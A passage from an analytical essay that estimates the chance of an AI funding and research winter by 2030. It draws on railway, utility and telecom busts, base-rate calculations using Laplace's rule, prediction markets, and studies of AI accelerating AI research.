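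Past busts support Remmelt's distinction. Railways, utilities and telecoms carriers all had large revenues when their booms ended. Railway building then fell by 77% in both Britain and the United States, utility construction by 86% and US telecoms investment by 52%. Each fall met the funding threshold for a winter, yet use of all three technologies was higher a decade later.

Investment can collapse while revenue grows because companies build mainly to serve additional demand. Suppose data centers need $3 of equipment for every $1 of yearly revenue, and a sixth of the equipment needs replacing each year. In a year when revenue rises 60%, from $100 billion to $160 billion, builders spend $180 billion on new capacity and $50 billion on replacements. If revenue rises only 5% the next year, they spend $24 billion on new capacity and $80 billion on replacements. Their total spending falls 55%,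 from $230 billion to $104 billion. If growth stays at 5%, spending remains below half its peak for another two years.

A milder slowdown does much less damage. If revenue growth drops from 60% to 20%, spending in the example falls by 23%.

How far spending falls also depends on how long the equipment lasts. If it lasted 40 years instead of six, the slowdown to 5% would cut spending by 81%, because builders would have little to replace. That is close to what happened to railways and utilities. Short-lived chips should therefore limit how far AI spending can fall, unless owners save money by running old chips for longer.

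Revenue is more likely to keep a technology in use than to keep frontier research funded, because a company short of money will usually serve its customers first. After the American nuclear boom, for example, utilities ordered no new reactors for decades, while existing ones generated more and more electricity.

Some of AI's revenue may also come from customers funded by the boom. Dario Perkins, chief macro strategist at the research firm TS Lombard, wrote in October 2026 that about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue came from 1% of their customers, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. He described most of those customers as loss-making AI start-ups that depend on venture capital. If Perkins is right, a funding bust could cut the use of AI more than the railway bust cut rail travel, because passengers did not need railway shares to rise to pay for their tickets. However, Anthropic's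 revenue kept growing quickly while start-up funding fell.

Revenue makes a repeat of 1974 unlikely, because a few officials can't end a business with millions of customers. A bust is still possible, though, and it might or might not slow research.

### Counting winters by the year

The simplest forecast comes from the calendar. AI research is about 70 years old, counting from 1956, and by the usual account two winters have begun in that time. If the chance is the same every year, it is 2/70, or about 2.9%. The chance that at least one winter begins in the four years from 2027 to 2030 is

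1 − (1 − 2/70)⁴ = 11%.

If 1974 does not count, the same formula with 1/70 gives 6%.

There is a good case for leaving 1974 out of the precedents. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thought the promise of important applications had sustained AI's overall funding from government and industry in the 1970s. Danny Hillis found the MIT laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited in 1974, but by the time he joined a few years later, researchers were struggling to extend their simple demonstrations to larger problems. His account suggests that some research became harder, but it contains nothing about budgets.

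A calendar count also includes many years, such as 1995, when investors already avoided AI and there was no boom to end. Counting only the booms, from 1956 to 1974, 1980 to 1987 and 2012 to 2026, leaves 39 years. Two winters in those 39 years imply a 19% chance of another by the end of 2030, or 10% if only one winter is counted. If the current boom began with ChatGPT in 2022, the total falls to 29 boom years, and two winters imply a 25% chance.

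### Counting by the boom

Both finished AI booms ended in winters, by the usual account. A simple average of two out of two would make a third winter certain, which is far too confident. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for short records like this. If an outcome has occurred s times in n cases, the chance that it occurs in the next one is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with each outcome. The rule gives 50% with no cases at all and 75% with two winters in two booms.

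The formula follows from assuming at the outset that every underlying rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Each rate p is then weighted by p², the chance of two winters in two booms at that rate. The weighted average of all the rates is (1/4) ÷ (1/3), or 3/4. The underlying rate is still very uncertain, with a 95% range of 29% to 99%. The starting assumption is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases to the two real ones, so it influences the 75% as much as the history of AI does.

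| What the forecaster counts | Winters | Calculation | Chance of a winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 1956 | 2 in 70 | 1 − (68/70)⁴ | 11% by the end of 2030 |
| Years since 1956, without 1974 | 1 in 70 | 1 − (69/70)⁴ | 6% by the end of 2030 |
| Boom years | 2 in 39 | 1 − (37/39)⁴ | 19% by the end of 2030 |
| Boom years, without 1974 | 1 in 39 | 1 − (38/39)⁴ | 10% by the end of 2030 |
| Finished AI booms | 2 in 2 | 3/4 | 75%, with no deadline |
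| Finished AI booms, without 1974 | 1 in 2 | 2/4 | 50%, with no deadline |
| All seven past booms | 2 in 7 | 3/9 | 33%, with no deadline |

Most of the gap between 11% and 75% comes from whether the forecaster counts years or AI booms. Laplace's rule accounts for less of it, since applying the rule to years gives about 15% for 2027 to 2030. The estimate is much lower when counting years because no winter began in 68 of them, whereas no past AI boom ended well.

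The two figures also cover different periods. The 75% is the chance that this boom ends in a winter at any point, even as late as 2040. Earlier AI booms lasted 18 and seven years, and the current one will be 18 years old in 2030 if it began in 2012. If it has an even chance of ending by then, the chance of a winter by 2030 is half of 75%, or about 38%.

Boom years are the most sensible of the three units. They exclude periods when AI had little room to decline, while taking into account how long the current boom has lasted. The answer still depends on when each boom began, which historians decide in hindsight.

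A stricter count might find no winters, because nobody has shown that total AI funding halved after 1974, and DARPA cut its AI budget by only about a third after 1987. In that case, Laplace's rule gives a 5% chance of a winter by the end of 2030 if we count years, and a 25% chance with no deadline if we count AI booms.

### From a bust to a winter

If AI is one of the great construction booms, a bust is the normal outcome. Three quarters of the buildout booms in Gildea's sample ended in a bust, and just over half of the steep share price rises that Greenwood and colleagues studied led to a crash. Neither study measured use, but historians who have measured the use of railways, electricity and telecoms found that it kept growing or soon recovered after the busts.

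A winter also requires a sharp slowdown in frontier research. This happened in two of six precedents (the five network busts in the first table and nuclear power), once in fiber optics and once in reactor design. Laplace's rule gives a 3/8 chance that a bust brings such a slowdown. Multiplying this by the three-in-four chance of a bust gives a 28% chance of a winter, or about 14% by the end of 2030 if the timing is again 50/50.

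This calculation is rough. Nuclear power is on the list because it went badly, which makes the figure too high. But railway engineers needed much less of the boom's money for their research than AI developers do, which makes the figure too low for AI. The calculation also assumes that any bust that slows research would keep funding down for years.

### Published forecasts of a winter or a bust

Erich Grunewald's *The prospect of an AI winter* (2023) gives the best-defined published forecast of a winter and one of the lowest, a 5% chance by 2030. It defines a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI. The two winters between 1956 and 2023 implied a chance of around 20% by 2030, so Grunewald thought a winter had become much less likely than AI's history suggested.

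Grunewald, who worked on AI governance, blamed the earlier winters mainly on AI's failure to produce impressive results. He expected chatbots to become profitable within a year or two and hardware to keep improving. He also pointed to self-driving cars, which had badly missed expectations without losing their funding. Self-driving companies raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average for the previous decade. He therefore thought that if language models disappointed, investment might plateau instead of collapsing.

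His definition doesn't consider research, and he later called it perhaps too inclusive. By his figures, corporate investment in AI fell 49% from 2014 to 2015, just short of his threshold, during what people now remember as the rise of machine learning. A bad year for investment is therefore weak evidence of a winter unless research also slows.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, were much more pessimistic. In September 2024 they put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 33%, according to a list of related questions on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The list doesn't define a winter, so the figure can't be compared directly with Grunewald's.

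Most recent questions concern share prices instead:

- Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* stood at 20% for the end of 2026 and 41% for the end of 2027 in May 2026. A pop means that a fund of seven large technology companies falls at least 35% within ten trading days.
- Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028* stood at 39% in April 2026. It refers to a sustained downturn, and one trader complained that the rules did not make clear what would qualify.
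- Polymarket, where traders bet real money, gave a 6% chance that the bubble would burst by the end of 2026, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported on October 10.

The Polymarket figure now looks too low, since AI shares fell sharply over the next two months. It may still prove right, depending on what counts as bursting. One trader objected to the ten-day rule on Manifold because shares could halve a little too slowly to trigger it. The Nasdaq's 78% fall after March 2000 took two and a half years.

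Economists at the University of Cambridge and London Business School studied whether AI shares were in a bubble. They used specially trained language models to go through about 796,000 articles that *The Economist* had published over 170 years, and scored the roughly 468,000 that discussed financial markets in some depth for signs of speculation. The index based on these scores implied a 97% chance of an AI bubble in September 2026 and a 94% chance of a bubble before the dot-com crash (Wilkins 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). The 97% is the highest of several estimates in the study (The Intellectualist 2026, *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*). The economists also found that financial journalists often raise false alarms. A bubble can last for years, so we could correctly identify one without knowing when it would burst.

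Warnings of a winter have also been premature. Fortune (2025) reported in October that AI's customers and investors increasingly doubted that revenue would ever justify the spending. Over the next year, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold and AI progress sped up. The skeptics may still be right about the spending, but AI itself did not stall in 2026.

Perkins, in one of the most detailed forecasts, expects the spending boom to end in early 2028, with American technology shares falling 40% and lenders losing $125–190 billion. The lost spending would take about 2 percentage points off US GDP and eliminate about 800,000 data center construction jobs. He expects only a mild recession, because other companies and households have little debt trouble and the Federal Reserve has room to cut interest rates. The forecast describes a bust in which spending would at best plateau, but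 it does not cover the pace of research.

His case rests partly on studies that estimate current investment would need $2.5–3 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 to be justified. That is about 14 times the current level and would require growth of more than 90% a year. In June 2026, nine forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave a 70% chance that the two leading AI developers would have a combined run rate above $1 trillion in 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of very roughly $120 billion in the fall of 2026, so they would need to grow about 65% a year to reach that level. Both forecasts could be right, because the two leading developers could pass $1 trillion and investors could still have paid too much.

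### The case that no precedent fits

AI is starting to do a substantial share of AI research, whereas railways could not design better railways and expert systems did very little to improve expert systems. If AI speeds up that research enough, neither the past AI winters nor the network busts are a good guide, and a new winter would have to start very soon to happen at all.

The main evidence is METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which drew on internal data and staff interviews, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests, and from October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year. METR's main estimate was a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

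METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Progress was 90% faster than before, and 80% of that increase would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. At the bottom of the wider range, the same calculation gives less than 1.1 times, which would hardly matter. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the public report omits the specific evidence.

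The 1.7-fold figure led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By their definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

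They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to versions that match the 1.7-fold figure, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's study or Anthropic's own data.

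The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario "AI 2027", a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little further change in August. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they inferred in November.

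They deserve credit for publishing the miss, but a model whose forecast was so far off in November could be wrong about 2027 too, in either direction. Forecasters on Metaculus have also moved toward earlier dates. Their median date for the first general AI system went from February 2033 in June 2026 to November 2030 in July.

The usual reply is that people in every boom have had a reason to think theirs was exceptional. Railway investors in 1845 had already seen railways recover from one crash. Telecoms executives in 2000 believed that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Even the idea of AI improving itself dates back to at least 1959, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978.

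Not all experts at the time shared Good's optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed one of the period's most extravagant forecasts to Marvin Minsky, but it may have been invented, as Minsky angrily denied making it.

The comparison with telecoms favors AI in one respect. The 100-day claim came from a company that was selling capacity, and independent measurements contradicted it. Measurements by METR, an outside group, support the claim that AI progress has accelerated. Good had no measurements of self-improvement. The reply is therefore a good reason to doubt confident dates, but it does not show that the acceleration is imaginary.

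A forecaster can lower the base rate to reflect the chance that self-improvement prevents a winter. Suppose that AI has a 50% chance of surpassing top experts before 2028, the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range, and that surpassing them would rule out a winter. The 11% forecast for 2027 to 2030 then falls to between 5% and 6%, and the 19% forecast to just under 10%. Someone who gives self-improvement only a 10% chance would barely lower either forecast.

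AI that improved itself quickly could also cause a different kind of winter, in which people deliberately slow its development. Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or a substantial slowdown. In October 2025, Manifold's *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat* gave an 18% chance that people would deliberately cause an AI winter before 2030, after polls in at least three wealthy countries had found that most people saw AI as a threat to humanity. Unlike the seven earlier downturns, such a winter would begin because AI worked too well, while customers were still paying for it and investors might still want to fund it.
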